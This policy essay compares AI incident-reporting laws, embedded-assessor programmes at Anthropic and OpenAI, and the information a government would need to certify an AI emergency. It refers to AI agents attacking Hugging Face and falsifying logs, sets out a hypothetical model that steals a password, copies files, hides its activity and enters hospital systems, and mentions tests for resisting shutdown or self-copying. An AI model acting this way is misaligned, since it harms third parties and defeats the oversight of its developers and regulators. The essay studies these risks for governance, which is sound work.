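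The EU's AI Act covers models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. That threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can therefore learn of a powerful model before its release.

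Under the AI Act, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The exact deadlines come from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach may have a shorter deadline than a death because it could still be spreading when the company discovers it.

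Signatories must also report a model's risks, and how they have reduced them, to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. They must keep updating incident reports and store them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, are still bound by the AI Act and must show compliance in some other way.

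The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It can require a developer to supply documents and information by a set date. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and it can make the company restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No American authority has comparable legal powers over these companies' models.

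Europe's rules are weakest for models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the code's incident duties apply across a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A signatory that follows the code closely would report an incident during internal testing, while a reluctant one could argue that it had no legal duty to. That argument would be harder to make if the model was a further-trained version of one already on sale in Europe.

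### Federal agreements and an abandoned rule

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint safety research. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its staff can learn more about a model's capabilities by testing it than by reading a summary. But the tests don't show what the model does inside the company, and a developer could end its agreement without breaking any law.

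In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required regular reports from frontier AI developers. President Biden had ordered such reporting in a 2023 executive order on AI. The proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to defence.

Companies would have had to tell the bureau each quarter whether they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. The same duty would have applied to very large computing clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions about how the company protected its models, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Companies would have had 30 days to answer these questions and seven days to answer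 any follow-ups.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the bureau never finished the rule. It would have given federal officials regular information on every covered developer and a right to ask for more. It would not have required incident reports, and its seven-day deadline was too long for a decision that must be made over a weekend. Some companies objected to reporting so often on commercially sensitive plans. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it did not replace the rule.

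### The duties compared

| Rule | Who reports | What and when | To whom | Can the recipient ask questions or enter? | Can it pass facts to national decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers; large ones for summaries | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; internal-use risk every three months | Cal OES; any suitable authority for 24-hour notices | No express power to do either | Yes for incident reports and employees' warnings; unclear for summaries |
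| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | As in California | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; internal-use risk every three months | Office in the Department of Financial Services; any suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Questions to three named contacts, with no deadline for answers; no entry | Yes, including summaries |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general; any suitable authority for 24-hour notices | Questions to three named contacts; redacted audit reports on request; no entry | Yes for incident reports; unclear for summaries |
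| EU AI Act and code, in force | Developers of models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of passing the threshold; model report before sale; incidents in 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Can demand information and test models; no express power to enter offices | To EU governments; to other countries under confidentiality agreements |
| US testing agreements | Developers that sign | Access to major new models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Can test models and ask questions, but only by agreement | Already a federal body |
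| Commerce Department proposal of 2024, never in force | Developers with very large training runs or clusters | Notice every quarter, then answers in 30 days | Bureau of Industry and Security | Follow-up answers in seven days; no entry | Already a federal body |

None of these bodies has staff with a legal right to be in a developer's offices, as a resident examiner is in a bank's.

### One Friday in December

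Suppose that at 3 p.m. on Friday, December 11, 2026, engineers at a large developer in San Francisco discover that an unreleased model they run internally used a password without permission and copied files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt. The engineers cut off the model's access, but they don't yet know whether other copies of the model have done anything similar. The developer has signed the European code and has a federal testing agreement.

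| Authority | What it would hold by Sunday evening | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | The last summary of internal-use risk, up to three months old | Probably none; December 26 if the case meets the deception test |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing under the new laws, which are not yet in force | None |
| EU AI Office | Perhaps a notice that the model exists; reports on the developer's earlier models | December 16, if the event is a serious breach and the rules cover this model |
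| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Results of its own tests, if the developer has submitted the model | None |
| White House | Whatever somebody chooses to pass on | None |

No law would require the developer to tell any of them about the Friday event by Sunday. The company that lost its files might notice first and call the FBI, just as Hugging Face went to law enforcement in July, but that company might not know whose model was responsible.

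If the same thing happened on Friday, January 8, 2027, New York and Illinois would have the names of people to call. Even if the event counted as a critical safety incident, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, until 3 p.m. on Monday, January 11. Under the same deadline in March 2023, the first report on Signature Bank's Friday run would not have been due until after the bank had closed.

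The result changes if the model is also hiding its activity from the engineers and has entered a hospital's systems, where it could endanger patients. Hiding its activity would probably count as deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk, and the threat to life would trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. The developer would then have to notify some authority by 3 p.m. on Saturday. That authority might be a local police force, which none of the three state laws requires to inform the federal government.

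The state reporting forms would give that authority little useful information. They require the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. An official deciding whether to declare an emergency would also need to know how many copies of the model were running, what they could reach, and whether the company could stop them. Signature's regulators had to ask repeatedly to get answers of that kind.

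There is a reasonable case for keeping the definition of an incident narrow. If developers had to report every time an agent exceeded its permissions, a small state office could miss a serious incident among trivial ones, much as the CFTC saw nothing alarming in Long-Term Capital Management's accounts.

But a narrow definition is much easier to defend when the recipient can ask about events outside it. Bank supervisors can question a bank about anything, whether or not it had to file a report. If an official in Washington heard a rumour about the San Francisco model on Saturday morning, they could telephone the developer, but no American reporting law would require the developer to answer fully or at all.

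## Outside assessors inside AI companies

An official who calls an AI developer on a Saturday has no right to an answer, but an outsider already working in the developer's offices might know it. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the promise the same day.

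Amodei named bank supervision as a precedent. According to *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a CNBC report, he proposed giving assessors long-term placements, about the same access as a company's own risk staff, and the right to publish their findings with limited redactions. He also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is even roughly right, a government might soon need what these assessors know.

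### The case for working inside

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a lab that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, also notes that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and nobody can test these procedures from outside.

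GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that developers can protect their secrets better when assessors work under the company's own security controls. Developers have reason to worry about their secrets. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

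### What Anthropic delivered

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-person team has company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

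Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged communications with its lawyers, and the design of its models. It worries that the design could leak because the assessors may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share design details when a question requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the assessment team's findings.

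METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic defended the arrangement by comparing itself to a large bank. Such a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour in time. Clubic reports that Anthropic admitted the comparison was imperfect.

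Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, under a system with three levels of access, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. An investment on that scale makes Accenture's independence harder to establish than METR's, even if Accenture spends its own money.

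### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors on September 22. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

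| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
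| Transluce, a nonprofit lab, for six weeks from early December | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

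OpenAI's rules on conversations between assessors and employees are stricter than Anthropic's. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal.

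OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", is essential. Readers of that explanation would know that evidence was missing, but not what it showed.

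Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter limit on publication. Transluce controls its report, but it may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Outsiders know least about those models, and the one that drove most of the July attack was a research prototype. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

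### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

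Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized OpenAI's power to approve assessors' team members and set different terms for each assessor. It also reported that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms support part of the article's criticism because they let OpenAI screen each staff member for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

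The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the July attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information while working with outside safety researchers. Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining staff may now hesitate to speak freely to assessors.

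OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Altman had promised something larger than a pilot, although a new programme can reasonably start small, and six people with source code and training records can learn a great deal in four months. Mowshowitz also observes that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That gap matters in an emergency. In July OpenAI's staff received alerts and decided that the tests could continue, and an assessor who studied only the models would have missed that decision, which was the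 most important part of the episode.

### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. The steps are voluntary, so a company could end its programme without breaking the law.

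OpenAI said that its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge. A company could probably satisfy the accord's wording, as quoted by NPR, by inviting one evaluator for a short visit, whereas the employee-like access that Altman pledged would let assessors follow its work from day to day. If OpenAI measures itself against the accord, the weaker standard may become the normal one for all six companies.

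### Compared with resident examiners

| Question | Resident examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Banks, through compulsory fees in the OCC's case | METR raises its own funds | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing |
| Who chooses them? | The agency | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| What may they see? | All the bank's affairs, with power to question officers under oath | Most of what internal risk staff see | Selected models, records and people |
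| How long do they stay? | Years | Long term, under Amodei's proposal | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Whom must they tell? | Their agency | The public, through METR's reports | The public after redactions, and a board committee in Transluce's case |
| What can they stop? | Their agency can restrict business and remove managers | Nothing | Nothing |

Payment is probably the least important difference. Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but they cannot dismiss the OCC or pick a more agreeable examiner. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it does not need any one developer's money. But it needs developers to give it access, and they could decline to invite it back after a harsh report.

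Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that assessors would resemble an internal compliance department if companies chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions. She stressed that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity or, in extreme cases, close it. Without such powers, she said, she did not know what the assessors would be doing. She conceded that bank supervision had failed to prevent major collapses and was expensive for banks.

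In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with the lack of power to stop AI systems. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. They write that outsiders at most AI labs can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose that a company first publish who inside it can stop a system. A contract could then give an outside supervisor that power, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. They argue that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later.

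Their criticism is strongest when the aim is to prevent harm. When certifying an emergency, the official would hold the power to act and the assessor would supply the facts. On the Sunday in March 2023 when officials protected SVB's depositors, resident examiners passed what they knew to people who could decide. Assessors still get more reliable facts when a company can be punished for misleading them. A bank knows that its regulator can punish it for misleading an examiner, but a developer faces no such penalty for misleading METR.

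An assessor who has just arrived would struggle to tell an unusual night of agent activity from a normal one, and Transluce's six weeks equal the shortest ordinary bank examination. GovAI recommends continuous assessments of how companies monitor their agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Like a Call Report, the quarterly reports would give officials useful background but little information about the current weekend.

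Access also has to produce evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, later wrote that the AI agents they used to analyse the records often missed key details or got things wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes making assessors' access more useful by having them try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including one that no model has tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. An official could learn more from a disproved claim than from a general account of the company's safety work. But the method depends on someone having made the right claim beforehand. Bank stress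 tests showed the same weakness when interest rates rose.

### Whether an assessor could warn a government

Suppose the developer in the December 11, 2026 example, whose unreleased model copied another company's files, is OpenAI. Transluce's staff would have been there for about a week. If they saw the evidence, they could not publish it, because the model exists only inside the company. They could take a disagreement to their OpenAI contact, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce's published terms name no government body and set no deadline for anyone to pass on a warning.

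At Anthropic, METR could publish an account of the incident without the company's permission, after Anthropic had checked whether anything needed redacting. Officials would read the warning at the same time as everybody else. Publishing could be dangerous if the account described a weakness that attackers could use before anyone repaired it. Bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential for a similar reason, but they can still share their worries with other agencies the same night. Anthropic said in September that embedded evaluators could report incidents, but it did not specify who would receive the reports.

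The AI incident laws in California, New York and Illinois would not require an assessor to report either, because they put that duty on developers. An assessor could probably use California's channel for public reports, but the state's whistleblower protection covers employees, and an outside assessor is not the developer's employee. OpenAI (2024) tells its staff that it does not prohibit them from reporting concerns to agencies that enforce the law. It is unclear whether this also applies to assessors, or to reports made to an emergency office with no enforcement role.

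A broad confidentiality clause could therefore stop an assessor from calling federal officials even if it never mentioned governments. An assessor who called anyway might be sued for breach of contract and would probably lose access. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection to individuals who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That probably covers a report that a model copied another company's files, but it might not cover a report that a model deceived its developer without breaking into anything. The assessor would have to decide quickly whether the law applied, perhaps without a lawyer.

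GovAI calls for clear ways to escalate a concern. If these included a contract clause that let assessors warn a named agency in confidence, the legal risk would largely disappear. The commercial pressure on assessors would remain as long as the developer decided whether to invite them back.

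## What a government would need on file to certify an AI emergency within days

An embedded assessor who wanted to warn the US government about a dangerous model would need to reach an official with the power to act. In early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain provided for an AI emergency certification, a formal finding that an AI system or event is dangerous enough to give the government exceptional powers. Officials would have to use powers that legislators wrote for other purposes.

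### Who could make the finding today

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranked the American statutes that officials might adapt. The Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act were among the most promising, and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 was less so. None fits well. The economic powers act, for example, requires the President to declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, a condition that would be hard to meet if a model escaped from its developer in San Francisco.

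Anthropic halted access to two of its frontier models on June 12, 2026, because of US export restrictions and restored it on July 1, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export rules control who may receive a technology, but they don't require anyone to establish how dangerous a model is. They would also do little about a model that a developer runs only inside its own US offices.

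In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the response under existing authorities. These tasks are advisory and don't include certifying an emergency. Clayton has never worked in the technology industry, but Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he represented Goldman Sachs during the 2008 crisis and Barclays when it bought Lehman's assets, so he has seen from the companies' side how an emergency is handled over a weekend.

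The nearest European equivalent is in the AI Act. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk. The Act sets no emergency timetable for these steps, and the Commission may not hear of an incident. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach in Australia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute thinks part of the reason may be uncertainty about which incidents developers must report.

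Britain has no frontier AI law. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. An AI system that disabled hospital networks would probably meet that test, but a warning that an unreleased model could do so would be less likely to, because the emergency has to be happening or about to happen.

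### What the proposed powers would require

Several bills would fill the American gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, order a company to slow or shut down a system. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline, would create emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A Senate draft would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

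On November 16, California's Government Operations Agency recommended letting state officials halt an AI model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

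Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a stricter procedure. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. No other federal body could halt a model on its own.

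California's design is closer to the systemic risk exception, where officials act on a broad standard and answer for it later. Anthropic's design offers better protection against a rash or political shutdown, though Anthropic would be among the companies that benefit. A judge can rule within hours, but only if officials already have the evidence, so Anthropic's stricter procedure makes a good file more important. Its timetable is also slow for an emergency, because independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk after finding it.

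The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the department might have had no power over the event that prompted the bill.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the California and SAFE AI proposals for not defining what evidence would justify a shutdown. The systemic risk exception doesn't define what evidence would justify its use either. But bank officials could rely on decades of shared practice in measuring how fast a bank was losing cash, while officials dealing with AI have nothing comparable.

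### Three questions taken from the bank finding

To protect SVB's depositors, officials had to establish that the bank had failed, that the cheapest way of resolving it would seriously harm others, and that their plan would prevent or soften the harm. An AI certification could rest on the same structure:

1. What has the system done, or what can it do?
2. Who will suffer harm if the government does not act?
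3. Would the proposed measure help?

The condition of an AI system is harder to establish than a bank's. Signature's regulators could compare the cash the bank would have on Monday with the payments it owed. No similar comparison shows that people have lost control of a model. Officials would have to work that out from logs, alerts and test results, and would often be judging what the system might do next.

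Most of the harm would fall outside the developer, just as officials in bank crises feared harm to other banks. A developer can usually say which servers its agents have entered, but not whether a hospital that owns one of them could treat patients without it. Officials would have to ask the hospital, or a health agency that already knew how hospitals use their computers.

In an AI emergency, officials might cut agents off from the internet, suspend a model's internal use, halt its training, or order a cloud company to switch off the machines. Cutting the connection achieves little if a copy of the model already runs elsewhere. Switching off a model that thousands of companies rely on could cause some of the harm officials want to prevent. Bank officials faced a milder version of this problem, because protecting depositors cost money and encouraged risk-taking but did not interrupt anybody's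 business.

### What belongs in the file

Routine reports work well for short lists that officials need before anything goes wrong. Officials need direct access to facts that change by the hour. It is better for developers to keep bulky or highly sensitive records themselves and be ready to hand them over within a set time, as the FDIC requires of banks with many accounts.

| What officials need | Question it helps answer | How they should get it | How often it needs refreshing |
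|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training and in internal use | What can it do? | Sent routinely | Monthly, and within a day when a new model enters internal use |
| Test results, with the version tested | What can it do? | Sent routinely | With each new internal model, and monthly during long training runs |
| Agent permissions: the systems, passwords and networks agents can use | What can it do? Who will suffer harm? | Reachable at once | Continuously, with a weekly summary |
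| Agent logs | What has it done? | Kept ready, searchable within hours | Continuously, with at least six months kept |
| Monitoring alerts | What has it done? | Reachable at once | Continuously, with weekly totals sent routinely |
| Computing sites, including cloud companies' | Would the measure help? | Sent routinely | Monthly, and whenever a frontier model moves |
| Custody of model weights: who holds each copy, and where | Would the measure help? | Kept ready | With every new copy |
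| Services that would fail in a shutdown | Who will suffer harm? Would the measure help? | Kept ready, with a summary sent routinely | Quarterly |
| Shutdown procedure and the results of drills | Would the measure help? | Sent routinely | After every drill, at least twice a year |
| Named contacts with authority to act | All three | Sent routinely | On every change, with a monthly test call |

These intervals are judgements, and a regulator would need to adjust them with experience. The July attack and the Australian Medicare breach give some guidance, because deleting logs after a month would have destroyed the early evidence in both. Agents also falsified some of the July records, so developers should store the logs where no agent can edit them.

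Weekly totals of alerts show what is normal. An official who hears that a developer had 40 serious alerts overnight needs to know whether it usually has 35 or 2.

California's report calls for more than a written shutdown plan. Developers would agree with cloud companies on how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent technical bodies would regularly test the arrangements, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The tests would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research. That figure belongs with the list of models, because a company whose models are building their successors may soon have models that its file doesn't cover.

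The list of dependent services will be the hardest to compile. A developer knows who its customers are, but often not how they use the model. One hospital may use it to draft letters and another to check drug doses. Customers would have to supply some of this information, perhaps through the agencies that already regulate them. Officials who waited until the emergency to ask would be unlikely to finish over a weekend.

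Two other proposals would help build the file. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines registers of frontier models and a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. In July, a reliable identifier could have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents about a week sooner. But an escaped agent might drop its identifier or steal another. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This suits an emergency file because the dangerous model may be one officials have never heard of.

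### How fast the file goes out of date

One common measure of AI capability is task length, the longest task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the best models' task length doubles every four months, their current task length is 2^(m/4) times the figure in a file m months old. That is about 1.5 times for a ten-week-old file (2.3 months) and 8 times for a year-old audit.

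| Age of the file | If task length doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Ten weeks | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Three months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

Suppose a developer's best model could complete a ten-hour task when the developer filed its report. If task length kept doubling every four months, the best model could complete a task of about 15 hours after ten weeks and 80 hours after a year. Illinois's annual audits could therefore understate the task length that the developer's current model can handle by a factor of eight, and California's quarterly summaries could understate it by a factor of 1.7.

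Bank figures go out of date more slowly. Even SVB, an unusually fast-growing bank, doubled its assets only about every two years. At that rate, a ten-week-old Call Report would understate the bank's size by 6 or 7 percent.

The smooth curve is also an average, because task length usually jumps when a developer finishes a better model. If a developer introduces a model every four months, each with twice the task length of the last, a ten-week-old file has about a 57 percent chance of understating task length by a factor of two, and is otherwise exactly right. Officials would learn more from a one-line notice on the day a new model enters internal use than from a thorough quarterly report, so the table ties several duties to events.

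Slowing the cycle would have a similar effect. On November 30, Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait is meant to keep humans involved in AI development, but it would also give officials two or three months to read the test results before a newer model made them obsolete.

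Task length is only a proxy for danger. It measures what a model can complete in a test, at a success rate too low for most employers. It does not measure how the model tends to behave, how many copies are running, which systems they can access, or how good the developer's safeguards are. A model with a modest task length and the passwords to a hospital's network may be more dangerous than a far more capable model with no outside access. A model may also be unusually good at one harmful skill, such as finding flaws in software. An eightfold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean eight times the danger, and the danger could rise overnight while task length stays the same.

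### Three proposals for collecting the information

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees. They would also see how a company used models it had not released.

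Wills's supervisors would also have discretion. They might begin by passing good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence. Wills thinks this flexibility suits a field where regulators cannot yet write sensible detailed rules. He accepts that discretion is dangerous in itself. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would achieve the aim.

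The licence is the most useful part of the plan in an emergency, because a company that could lose its right to train models has a strong reason to answer officials quickly, even on a weekend. Wills does not set out an emergency procedure, but the supervisors he proposes could supply most of the facts in the table.

Michael Bennett, a GovAI fellow, builds on Wills's work. He thinks officials overseeing AI companies need broad rights to information, continuous monitoring, and staff who concentrate on one company for long enough to understand it. In his view, they don't have to work from the company's offices, and the common comparison with the inspectors based permanently at American nuclear plants is misleading.

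Bennett's supervisors would use computers to monitor a constant flow of standard data, as is already done for trades on American securities markets. They would also meet regularly with the company, from its board down to its specialists, and occasionally study one subject in depth. They would want whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, including agents' written reasoning, logs, and versions of models without the usual safeguards. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

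He argues that the government could afford such close attention because only three to six American companies work at the frontier. Teams of 15 to 20 for each company, like those the Federal Reserve has used for the largest banking companies, would total 45 to 120 people. That is few staff for a government but a large share of the people qualified for the work. Fees from the developers could pay for the teams, as banks' fees pay for the OCC.

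Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, is more concerned with dangers that build up across the whole industry. He proposes that company staff, outside testers and researchers send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the technical assessment. The coordinator would pass each report to one of four groups, responsible respectively for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance how to respond, and could take the most serious cases to the National Security Council.

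Mehta would also score each model in three ways. One score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do by multiplying the computing power used to train it by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and, because it runs in a sealed environment, a reach of only 0.01 would score 0.8. If engineers connect it to the company's internal tools and its reach rises to 0.2, its score rises to 16, 20 times as high, without any retraining. This is a good reason to update the list of agent permissions much more often than the test results. Mehta adds that a very capable model should never score near zero merely because it is sealed off today.

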